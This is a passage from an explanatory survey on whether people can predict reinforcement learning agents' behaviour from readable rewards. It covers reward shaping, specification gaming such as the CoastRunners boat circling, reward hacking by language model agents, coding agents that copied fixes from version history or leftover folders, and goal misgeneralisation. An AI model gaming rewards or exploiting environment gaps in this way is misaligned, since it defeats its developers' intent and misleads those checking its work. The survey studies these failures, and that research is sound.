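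The starting position also affects what the robot does. In the version with the empty cell, a robot that starts on B goes straight to C. A robot that starts on the empty cell shuttles forever, because that returns 10.53 and going to C returns only 9.

The optimal choice in the original layout switches at a discount factor of about 0.894, a threshold that a reader could not guess from the numbers 2 and 10 alone.

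### Different rewards, the same behaviour

Potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, can make a reward look completely different without changing the optimal behaviour. Suppose Φ, called the potential, is 5 for B and 0 for the other cells, and γ = 0.9:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| B to A | 2 | 2 + 0 − 5 = −3 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
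| B to C | 10 | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 |

A round trip from B to A and back is worth −3 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 1.05, so endless shuttling returns 1.05/0.19 = 5.53, which is more than the 5 for leaving. Yet somebody who reads the last column will probably think the designer wants to keep the robot away from A.

Both returns are exactly 5 lower than before, and this is no accident. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms contribute

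(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) terms cancel in the same way, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent can't change where it starts, so every course of action from there gains or loses the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

The proof requires any state that ends the episode to have a potential of zero. If C had a potential of 1 and the other cells 0, entering C would earn 10.9, and the robot would leave.

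Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this result and a converse in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The converse is that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than this kind of shaping or multiplying the reward by a positive number can make the wrong policy optimal. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975 and add that shaping also preserves nearly optimal policies.

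The robot's reward of 2 for entering A is the unsafe kind of addition. A designer who wanted to encourage visits to A without changing the optimal policy could start with a reward of 10 at C only, and give A a potential of 2.22. Entering A would then earn 2, but going back to B would earn −2.22, which discounts to −2, so the round trip would earn nothing in total.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes an early case of the same mistake. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

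### A learned reward with the wrong rule

The shaped reward above was designed to preserve behaviour. Michaud and colleagues found a learned reward that was wrong, yet agents trained on it still did well.

Their agent moved around a small grid with one goal block, placed at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 for a step that covered the goal and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a neural network to reproduce this reward from an expert's steps. This should have been an easy case, because the network learned from true rewards rather than people's judgments.

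Michaud and colleagues then measured which pixels affected the network's output most. The output depended mainly on the picture after the step, although the true rule also uses the picture before the step to find the goal. They guessed that the network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal is visible and 1 if none is. The two rules agree in this grid because the agent hides the goal by standing on it.

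To check, they created images that would never occur in the task. When they removed the goal, the network output a reward close to 1. When they added a second goal and put the agent on one of the two, it output about 0, although the correct reward was 1. With many goals, it output a strongly negative reward.

Next they changed the task by putting goals in both corners. The learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise, while the true rewards were 1 and 0. But agents trained on the learned reward did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true one, probably because reaching a goal still scored better than anything else they could do.

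Michaud and colleagues imagine a different environment, with an object that removes every goal from the grid when the agent touches it. The wrong rule in the learned reward would send the agent straight to that object, and the true return would be zero.

They also tried two Atari games, with less encouraging results. In Seaquest, the learned reward relied mostly on the score displayed on the screen. In Breakout, it relied on the ball, because the displayed score updates one step too late to be useful. The researchers then hid the score and trained new agents. These are the agents' returns under the true reward:

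| Game | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 |

Hiding the score made the Seaquest reward much noisier and left the Breakout reward unchanged. Yet the Seaquest agent went from 41 to 58 per cent of the return of its counterpart trained on the true reward, while the Breakout agent fell from 39 to 35 per cent. Some of this may be chance, since the agents trained on the true reward also did worse with the score hidden. Still, a reader who knew only which reward had changed would have worried about Seaquest, when it was the Breakout agent that did worse relative to its counterpart.

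Michaud and colleagues say that their tools treat all changes in the output as equally important. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes every output but not the optimal policy, whereas swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states is a small change that can alter the policy completely.

### Rewriting the reward before anyone reads it

If many rewards lead to the same behaviour, people can read the simplest one. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) applies this idea to any reward by searching for potentials that make the shaped version as simple as possible.

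They measure simplicity in two ways. One is the average size of the reward, ignoring its sign, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. The other is the average change in reward from one step to the next, which favours smooth rewards. They suggest showing readers the best result on each measure.

For the three-cell robot, the first measure gives potentials of 9 for A and 10 for B. The reward for moving from B to A becomes 2 + 0.9 × 9 − 10 = 0.1, and the other two rewards become 0. These new rewards are a much better guide to the optimal robot's behaviour than the original ones. The robot earns a little for every trip to A and nothing for leaving, so it will obviously stay.

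However, the rewritten reward no longer shows that the designer assigned a reward of 10 to reaching C. It is also valid only for a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.89, the robot would go to C under the original reward but keep shuttling under the rewritten one.

Jenner and Gleave tested the method on a ten-by-ten grid with a simple reward, such as 1 for reaching the top right corner. They added several kinds of shaping to this reward, including random potentials, and each time the method recovered something close to the original.

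Jenner and Gleave also trained reward models on the same grids, using either comparisons or demonstrations, but these learned rewards were harder to simplify and still looked noisy after rewriting. In mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill, rewriting made the learned rewards significantly simpler but left some noise. Shaping can't remove that noise, so it probably reflects real errors in what the model learned, which are useful for a reader to see. Jenner and Gleave judged all of this from plots and didn't test whether other people could predict behaviour from the plots.

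Permitting more changes to the reward, such as all those Skalse and colleagues found to preserve the optimal policies of one particular task, might remove more noise, but the result could be misleading in a new environment. Jenner and Gleave acknowledge that even shaping isn't entirely safe, because it can make a task easier or harder to learn. Wiewiora (2003) proved that adding a potential has the same effect on some learning algorithms as changing their initial value estimates. Two rewards with the same optimal policy can therefore produce different agents if training stops early or gets stuck.

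### How hard the calculation can be

The rewritten reward made the robot easy to predict because most of the planning was done in rewriting it. The rewrite can go further and set each cell's potential to the best return available from it, which is 10.53 for B and 9.47 for A. Both shuttling moves then earn 0 and leaving earns −0.53. In any task, potentials chosen this way give the best action an expected reward of 0 and every worse action less than 0. A reader then only has to look one step ahead, but finding those potentials requires solving the task first.

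How hard it is to find an optimal policy depends mostly on how the task is described. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied tasks that come with a complete list of their states. Computers can find an optimal policy for these tasks in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the list's length.

Most interesting tasks have too many states to list. A warehouse with 50 doors, each open or shut, takes a page to describe but has 2⁵⁰ states, more than a quadrillion, and each extra door doubles the number. There are proofs that no shortcut works for every task with such a compact description.

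*The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1994) studies a network of servers with customers waiting at each one. A controller decides whom each server should serve next and where some customers go afterwards. The objective is a weighted sum, for example 3 points for every laptop repaired and 1 for every phone. This reward is about as simulatable and decomposable as any reward could be. Yet deciding whether a controller can reach a given score is EXP-complete, which means every method needs exponential time in the worst case. This is proven and doesn't depend on whether P equals NP. The result still holds when later services count for less, as in a discounted return.

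Other results point the same way:

- Littman (1997), in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, considered compactly described tasks in which the agent only has to reach a goal with sufficient probability. Deciding whether a successful plan exists is also complete for exponential time. If the plan may take only a polynomial number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which experts believe is very hard but nobody has proved.
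- Liberatore (2011), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, showed that some tasks with short descriptions have only enormously long policies, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Even a person who was handed such a policy could not read it.
- If the agent can't observe the full state, the question may have no general method of solution at all. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* attributes this result to Madani and colleagues in 1999.

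These are worst-case results, and many real tasks are far easier. They also limit the agent as much as the reader. If computing the optimal policy is infeasible, training won't find it, and the agent will end up with a policy that merely scores well. A reader then has to predict which of many imperfect policies training will produce, and knowing the reward helps little with that.

### What training finds

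The best-known example of a readable reward with a surprising result comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for making progress. The researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into others, but the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

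*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes the circling to reward shaping that isn't potential-based. The same kind of shaping keeps the three-cell robot away from C. Foreseeing the circling required knowing not only the scoring rule but also where the targets were and how quickly they came back.

The boat got more reward from circling than from racing. Ten years later, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that training can settle on a loop even when looping doesn't bring more reward than racing. They gave language models a simple boat race as a text grid, with rewards for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. A separate score, hidden from the models, measured whether they completed laps. The prompts did not mention laps or explain the rewards.

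| Model | What it did | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, no extra training | Completed laps | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, no extra training | Fell into shuttling between two cells | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion parameters), trained on the visible reward | Shuttled | About 22 | About 0 |

The model that completed laps earned slightly more of the visible reward than the models trained to maximise it. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it fits Çağatan and Zhao's explanation that the trained models discovered shuttling immediately and training reinforced it before they had ever completed a lap. Someone who had correctly worked out the optimal policy would have wrongly predicted that the trained models would complete laps.

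Another of their tasks shows this even more clearly, because the visible reward was exactly what the researchers wanted. The agent had to reach a goal on an island without entering the water, and lost 1 point per step. Entering the water ended the episode, so an agent that drowned quickly lost fewer points than one that wandered without finding the goal. The smaller models learned to head for the water. The 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal almost perfectly in one training run, but not reliably in others.

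Sometimes an agent's behavior is surprising because of something in its environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes agents that exploit a flawed reward from agents that exploit a gap in the environment, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. *Maco-RL* (2026) gives examples of the second kind from coding agents. One agent looked up the fix for a bug in the project's version history, and another copied a finished version of the missing code from a leftover folder. Studying the reward would not have revealed that these answers were available. The researchers then deleted the histories and copies.

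### The right reward and the wrong goal

In the examples so far, the agents behaved the same way in use as in training. An agent can also score perfectly in training on a correct reward, then use the same skills to pursue the wrong goal in a new situation. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a game in which an agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favour the first over the second.

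Three more of their experiments varied the ambiguity:

- An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training reward doesn't determine which choice is right.
- An agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, in mazes where keys were scarce. In new mazes with plenty of keys, it often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

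The problem also arises outside games. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent trained to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels that are always right. The agent might learn to report whether the code is correct or what a human engineer would conclude. Both policies are optimal in training, but they give different answers on code too difficult for the engineer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists both goal misgeneralisation and badly specified goals as ways AI models can come to conflict with their developers' intentions.

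More varied training helps a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes getting more out of such rare levels by training the agent to minimise its largest loss in any level, rather than its average loss. Suppose the coin is out of place in one level in 1,000. An agent that ignores it there loses 10 points in that level but only 0.01 on average, so training on the average can easily miss the problem. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible with approximately optimal training on the average loss, but not on the largest loss. In its experiments, existing methods based on the largest loss were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy that minimises it.

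Behaviour in new situations can also depend on earlier rewards. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Many were trained in two stages, for example to reach a red cross first and a black ring second. They then put each agent in mazes with every possible pair of objects and recorded which object it reached first. Goals from the first stage still influenced the agents' choices after the second, and shape usually mattered more than colour.

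Brown and Young also built a model that predicts these preferences from the training history. It gives a value to each colour and shape, and an object is worth the sum of its two values. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the goal reaches a fixed total. In a simplified version where all features are equally easy to learn, with a total of 4, the values change like this:

| | Red | Black | Cross |
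|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After further training on a black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In the second stage, the cross shape already supplies 2 of the 4 points, so black and cross gain only 1 each. The agent now values a red cross at 5 and a black cross at 4, so it prefers the red cross from the first stage, even though its latest reward was for the black cross.

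The full model uses ten such values, compared with 4.8 million parameters in each agent. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages fairly well, and it did better than a version that considered only the last reward. These results come from one type of network in simple mazes, with a single training run for each history. They are still good evidence that someone who knows an agent's whole training history can partly predict its behaviour in new situations.

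### Predicting the outcome but not the steps

A reader can sometimes predict where a trained agent will end up, as the passenger does on the way to the airport, but needs more than a readable reward to do so.

First, one outcome has to be worth more than any alternative. This can be easy to check. Suppose a robot in a maze of unknown layout earns 10 for reaching an exit, which ends the episode, and at most 0.5 for any other step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that never leaves can't earn more than 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If the exit is seven moves away, going straight there returns 10 × 0.9⁶ = 5.31. So if moves always succeed, the optimal robot must eventually reach the exit. This calculation doesn't require planning a route or seeing the map, but it also doesn't show which way the robot will go or what rewards it will collect before exiting.

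The original three-cell robot fails this check. Its largest reward apart from the exit is 2, so the same calculation gives an upper bound of 20 on the return for staying, and someone has to work through the details. CoastRunners fails by a wider margin, because finishing the race earned no points.

To predict the outcome from the reward, we also need the agent to be strong enough to achieve it, as Kasparov was at chess. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues describe that move as pivotal, but someone could have bet on AlphaGo to win without foreseeing it. A bet that the smaller models in the island task would reach the right outcome would have lost, although their reward also favoured it.

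Finally, training must have separated that outcome from others that usually accompany it. The CoinRun agent was competent and was rewarded only for getting the coin. A person could have predicted that it would get the coin in every level like the ones it had trained on. To predict what it would do when the coin was somewhere else, they would have needed to know that the coin had always been in the same place during training.

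## Can people predict behaviour from a reward they can read?

The calculations so far assume a reader who never makes a mistake or runs out of patience. Researchers have also tested real readers, using two kinds of task. In one, people describe an agent, for example by saying what it values most. In the other, they predict its next move or plan the best course of action themselves. An explanation can help with one task but not the other.

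Very few experiments show people a bare reward function and ask what a trained agent will do. Most of the evidence comes from similar tasks in simple games and grids.

### Checking the rules for capture the flag

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested people on logical specifications, which are constraints that allow or forbid plans, rather than rewards that rank them. The specifications used signal temporal logic, which adds expressions such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, along with time limits and numerical thresholds. For example, a rule might require a robot's height to stay below 1.69 between two given times.

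Every symbol in such a rule has an exact meaning, so engineers often call these specifications interpretable. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this kind of claim, and none included an experiment in which anyone other than the authors tried to interpret the specifications.

They then recruited 62 adults, some from a pool of volunteers among the general public and some from research groups that work with formal logic. Each person judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. A case consisted of a starting position and a specification for the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to avoid the red agents, who never moved, then reach a flag and bring it home. There were three possible answers:

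- Every plan that fits the specification wins.
- No plan can fit the specification.
- Some plan that fits the specification lets blue lose.

People got 45 per cent of the cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give about 33 per cent.

The symbols don't seem to have been the main obstacle. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. People tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Neither did the specification's length or depth of nesting, although all the specifications were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

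People were right more often than not when a specification guaranteed a win, but they were wrong more often than not when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it.

For example, a specification that says "never touch a red agent, and eventually reach the flag" allows a plan in which blue reaches the flag and stays there, which doesn't win. A reader may miss this plan because it is easy to imagine blue carrying the flag home. Someone who reads the three-cell robot's reward can make a similar mistake by imagining the robot going to C and not looking for anything that earns more.

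The 45 per cent figure doesn't apply to rewards, because rejecting a specification requires finding one bad plan that it allows, while predicting an optimal agent's behaviour from its reward requires finding the best plan. In both tasks, thinking of one plausible plan isn't enough.

People also couldn't tell when they had made a mistake. Their confidence was only 0.09 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The 13 people who knew formal logic well did somewhat better on average, but they were very confident throughout, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

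An easier task is to check whether a given sequence of events fits a formula. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) included this task in a study of students on a logic course and researchers who had used temporal logic before. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because everyone in the earlier study had some training and chose between two answers instead of three. Even so, the result is consistent with the idea that comparing written-down courses of action is easier than searching through all the possible ones. Right answers clearly outnumbered wrong ones in every case except one, which involved sequences that broke the formula, so these readers may also have been too ready to say that a sequence fit.

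Greenman and colleagues found that people made the most errors when they translated English into logic. Designers have to translate in this direction, and a mistake gives them a precise rule that doesn't mean what they intended. Two of the researchers had the idea for the study at a talk on robot planning, where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake he made while introducing the logic.

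Siu and colleagues are careful not to apply their numbers to real robots. Their participants were new to the task, had little at stake and did not know how often a specification was likely to be valid. The researchers suggest that people might do better if they saw example plans next to the rules, or if they had to choose the valid specification from several. Having to choose might make people less inclined to approve whatever specification they are shown.

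### Describing an agent that plays a game

An experiment with 124 students included the reward bars that Anderson and colleagues drew for their game-playing agent, one for each component of its expected return. None of the students studied computer science or had taken a course in AI. The agent controlled a tank surrounded by four objects and had to attack one of them each turn. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends.

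The researchers divided the students into four groups of about 30. One group saw only the game. Another also saw the reward bars, and a third saw the game with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's estimates. The last group saw both the bars and the maps. For each of 14 decisions, the students predicted which object the agent would attack and gave their reasons, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made its decisions.

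The order matters because the agent always attacks the object with the highest total. Anyone who saw the bars for the current decision could read off the answer, so the students had to predict it from the bars for earlier decisions.

The researchers gave marks mainly for saying that the agent behaves consistently, tries to maximise its score, prefers enemies to friends as targets, and prefers large, healthy targets. Students who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, wrote significantly better descriptions than students who didn't. But when the researchers compared each group separately with the group that saw no explanation, only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps did significantly better.

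Eight students noticed that the agent's value estimates exaggerated the losses from damage to its own side. One wrote that the AI "appears to be afraid of what might happen" on a map with four friendly forts. All eight had seen the bars, which is good evidence that the bars can reveal something very hard to see in the agent's behaviour. However, about 60 students saw the bars, so most of them missed the flaw.

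*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same experiment, also reports that students who saw reward bars rated the task as significantly more mentally demanding than students who saw only saliency maps. Students who saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

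### Predicting its next move

The same students' predictions were much less encouraging. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved with practice.

On four of the 14 decisions, at least three quarters of the students without an explanation predicted correctly, so there was little left to explain. On three others, the students without an explanation did best and those with both explanations did worst. On one of these, a student with no explanation correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while a student with both explanations tried to combine the agent's health, the enemies' health and which side each object was on.

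On two more decisions, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. No group did better than the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, and on one of them, every student who had seen only the reward bars was wrong.

The best evidence for the bars comes from three decisions involving enemy tanks. The agent ignored a tank unless it was the only enemy, which most students found hard to believe when the tank was threatening a friendly city. The two groups with reward bars made the most accurate predictions in all three cases. In one case, 13 of the 19 students who predicted correctly had seen the bars. The bars seem to have helped because they covered forts, towns and cities but not tanks, so students could work out that the agent had little reason to attack a tank.

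The bars may also have distracted the students. Those who had seen them often tried to predict the agent's next move by imagining the next set of bars. Students who had only the bars mentioned the current state of the game less often than any other group. Anderson and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether the bars helped people predict the agent's actions.

### Giving credit for near misses

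This result may be unclear because the researchers marked each prediction only as right or wrong. At the first decision, the agent's estimated values for its four possible targets were 31, −28, −284 and −313. A student who predicted the second-best target understood the agent much better than one who predicted the worst, but both scored zero.

Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, proposed giving partial credit. Their simplest measure is the loss in value:

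loss = V(agent's choice) − V(predicted choice),

where V is the agent's own estimate. At the first decision, picking the second-best target loses 31 − (−28) = 59 points, and picking the worst loses 344. A second measure counts how many places down the agent's ranking the prediction falls. This is useful when the values have no obvious meaning, but it treats a gap of 59 points the same as a gap of 256.

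The researchers applied both measures to the original predictions and still found no significant difference between the four groups. The p-values were 0.87 for value and 0.59 for rank, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. They also fitted a statistical model of the predictions and removed the least useful variables one at a time, starting with the type of explanation.

So the crude marking doesn't explain why the bars failed to improve predictions overall. But that failure doesn't prove the bars are useless. The groups were small, and when all 14 decisions are added up, the harm in some cases may cancel out the benefit in the tank cases, as Anderson and colleagues pointed out.

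Koujalgi and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 86 people and a larger choice of moves. The game was a version of noughts and crosses on a board of 36 squares, with four in a row to win. Seven groups saw different combinations of three displays, and an eighth saw none. The displays showed how highly the agent rated each square, which is closer to a Q-value than to a reward. These are the results for the four predictions that each person made:

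| Prediction | People who chose the right square, out of 86 |
|---|---|
| First | 10 |
| Second | 3 |
| Third | 3 |
| Fourth | 80 |

The fourth move won the game, so nearly everyone predicted it. On the second prediction, 62 per cent of people chose the same wrong square, but the agent had rated that square almost as highly as the one it took.

With right-or-wrong marking, the groups did not differ significantly. With partial credit, the only significant difference was on the first prediction, where people who saw a particular pair of displays did worse than everyone else. The p-value was 0.04, which could easily be chance given the number of comparisons.

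### Naming an agent's priorities

Other experiments have asked people to work out what an agent cares about most. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, this turned out to be quite different from reading its reward. One of the agents played Pac-Man with these rewards:

| Event | Reward each time | Agent's actual priority |
|---|---|---|
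| Eating a normal pill | 1 | First |
| Eating a power pill | 5 | Second |
| Eating a blue ghost | 20 to 160 | Third |

Someone who read only the middle column would probably rank the priorities in the opposite order. The agent concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them. The researchers couldn't read the priorities from the rewards either, so they watched each agent play several full games and looked at its Q-values.

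*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* used agents with different priorities in Pac-Man and in a motorway driving game. The final samples were 159 participants for Pac-Man and 127 for driving, excluding people who failed an attention check or rushed. Participants looked at a few scenes and said which component in each pair of reward components the agent prioritised.

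Only some participants saw reward bars with the scenes. The researchers chose scenes either at random or by picking the moments when the agent's choice made the biggest difference to its expected return. Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both games. Choosing the important moments helped only in Pac-Man when there were no bars.

Combining the bars with important moments may have helped people when an agent's rewards were close in size. For a driving agent that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people who saw bars for important moments answered correctly 55 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for people who saw bars for random moments. The margins of error overlap considerably, though.

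This test also suited the bars well, because the correct answers for Pac-Man came partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars show. The researchers acknowledge that this may explain why the bars did so much better than the choice of scenes.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) tried adding a different kind of information. Their videos show what the agent did alongside what would have happened if it had taken its second-choice action and then carried on as usual for a few steps. In a driving video, for example, if the second-choice action leaves the car in a slower lane, the viewer might guess that the agent values speed.

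They tested the videos with three driving agents. In the first study, each of 115 people saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw all the types except plain scenes. The table gives the average share of comparisons that people got right:

| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 0.31 | – |
| Videos of the alternative | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
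| Videos and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination of bars and videos did significantly better than either alone in both studies. In the second study, people always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them, but practice can't explain the first study's result. The bars show what the agent expects to gain from an action, and the videos show where the action leads, so it makes sense that people need both to work out an agent's priorities.

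People didn't necessarily like what helped them. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last of the three explanations, and one called it "too confusing". In the first, people who saw only the plain scenes had the lowest accuracy but gave the highest average satisfaction rating, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant. Asking people whether they find a reward understandable is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they understand it.

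Neither set of experiments tested whether people could predict what the agent would do next. It helps to know that a car's reward gives more weight to speed than to keeping to the right-hand lane, but to predict whether the car will overtake now, a person also has to consider the traffic, the risk of a crash and what the car could gain by waiting.

### Planning with a simplified reward

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, came closer to testing whether people can work out behaviour from a reward. Participants saw a map of the reward itself, often simplified, and used it to plan a route.

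The task used two five-by-five grids, in which each square had a reward between −1 and 1. The aim was to travel from a start square to a goal square and collect as much reward as possible. In one grid the rewards fell smoothly with distance from the best square, and in the other they were random. The map grouped the squares into one to eight coloured regions, so squares of the same colour looked equally good even if their rewards differed.

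The researchers described each map with two numbers, distortion and complexity. Distortion is the average squared error when someone uses the map to estimate the rewards. If two squares with rewards of 0.8 and 0.4 share a colour, the best estimate for both is 0.6, and each squared error is 0.2² = 0.04. Complexity is the amount of information the map contains about which square is which. Two regions of equal size give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits.

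To draw the maps automatically, the researchers used a method called the information bottleneck, which looks for the grouping that maximises

I(Y; Z) − βI(X; Z).

Here X is the square, Y is its reward and Z is its region on the map. I(Y; Z) measures how much a reader learns about the reward from the region, and I(X; Z) is the complexity. A larger β penalises complexity more, so the map has fewer regions. The researchers also made deliberately unhelpful maps, for example by grouping squares by column, to vary distortion without changing complexity.

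After seeing a map, people ranked squares by reward and drew what they thought was the best route. The researchers scored the answers with the feature-ranking and best-demonstration tests. They ran a second experiment with colours, which used one reward that changed smoothly and one that jumped. Each experiment had 45 participants after exclusions. The table shows how strongly the scores were correlated with the distortion of the map:

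| Task | Feature ranking | Best demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, smooth reward | −0.97 | −0.63 |
| Grid, random reward | −0.83 | −0.68 |
| Colours, smooth reward | −0.47 | Not significant |
| Colours, reward with jumps | −0.40 | Not significant |

A negative correlation means people did worse with more distorted maps. In every task, the correlation was weaker for planning a route than for ranking squares. Sanneman and colleagues think this is because turning a reward into a plan is an extra challenge.

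In the grid task, people with an accurate map could usually find a route close to the best one. Correlations don't show how well people did, but the line that best fits the combined results does. It puts the best-demonstration score at about 1.02 when the map has no distortion, where 1 is a perfect score, and at about 0.58 when the distortion is 0.2.

This is the clearest evidence in these studies that people can turn a readable reward into a correct plan. But the researchers chose tasks that people could solve optimally in pilot tests. A five-by-five grid has only 70 shortest routes between opposite corners, and a person can see most of the promising ones at a glance. The score also compares a person's route with the best possible route, which a trained agent might not have learned to take.

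In the colour task, the reward depended on how blue a colour was, and people planned a route through a grid of coloured samples. The explanation was a map laid over a separate colour chart, so people had to look up each sample's colour before comparing routes. The researchers think this extra step is one reason the planning scores no longer followed the quality of the map. Another reason is that some people with useless maps found the best route by luck.

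If the extra step causes the difficulty, written reward functions are likely to be difficult too, because they normally require the same step. The formula is separate from the task, so the reader has to work out what each term means in each situation before planning.

Sanneman and Shah had earlier compared a wide range of explanations in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). People reported a higher workload when the reward had more features, and they understood it less even when they could read what each feature was. This supports the view that rewards should be small. Direct information about the reward worked well at every level of complexity, but giving people all or nearly all of it increased their workload. When the reward had many features, grouping them into broader ones reduced the workload and supported understanding better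 than the other indirect explanations.

The later experiments also suggest that detailed explanations are tiring. In the random grid, workload rose clearly with the complexity of the map (correlation 0.53). In the other three tasks, the correlations were positive but not individually significant. Simplifying a reward to spare the reader effort may therefore make behaviour harder to predict, because a simpler map usually distorts the reward more.

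### Whether AI readers could replace people

Experiments with people are slow, which helps explain why there are so few. Anderson and colleagues needed 55 sessions of about two hours each to test 124 students. Researchers could run a language model on the same tests thousands of times in an afternoon, with each version of an explanation. Wehner and colleagues had already used a small neural network in place of human readers when they tested their pairs of trajectories.

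A language model could predict a competent agent correctly even if the explanation were useless, because it might recognise the game from its training data or work out a good move from the rules. People can do this too, as the students who saw no reward bars or saliency maps did on the easy decisions. A comparison group without explanations helps to detect the problem, but it doesn't show whether the readers who had an explanation relied on it.

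A stricter test is to change the explanation and see whether the prediction changes. For example, a researcher could tell a model that the three-cell robot gets 20 for reaching C instead of 10. Going straight to C would then return 20, compared with 10.53 for endless shuttling, so the prediction should change from shuttling to going straight to C. If the model gives the same answer in both cases, it is not using the reward properly. The researcher should also include changes that don't affect the correct prediction, such as doubling both rewards, to check that the model doesn't change its answer whenever the numbers change.

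Even a model that passes these tests may be a poor substitute for a human reader. It might follow a reward with a thousand terms, or write a program that finds the best policy, where a person would give up. The model could still help researchers find explanations with missing or misleading information before they recruit participants. They would then need to test the remaining explanations on the people who will use them.

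## Do the parts of a reward keep their meaning during training?

People also read a reward to change it. If each part means what its name suggests, raising the weight on one part should produce more of the behaviour it names and leave other behaviours roughly unchanged. A designer can make this prediction before training begins, so it is a harder test of decomposability than explaining a score an answer has already received.

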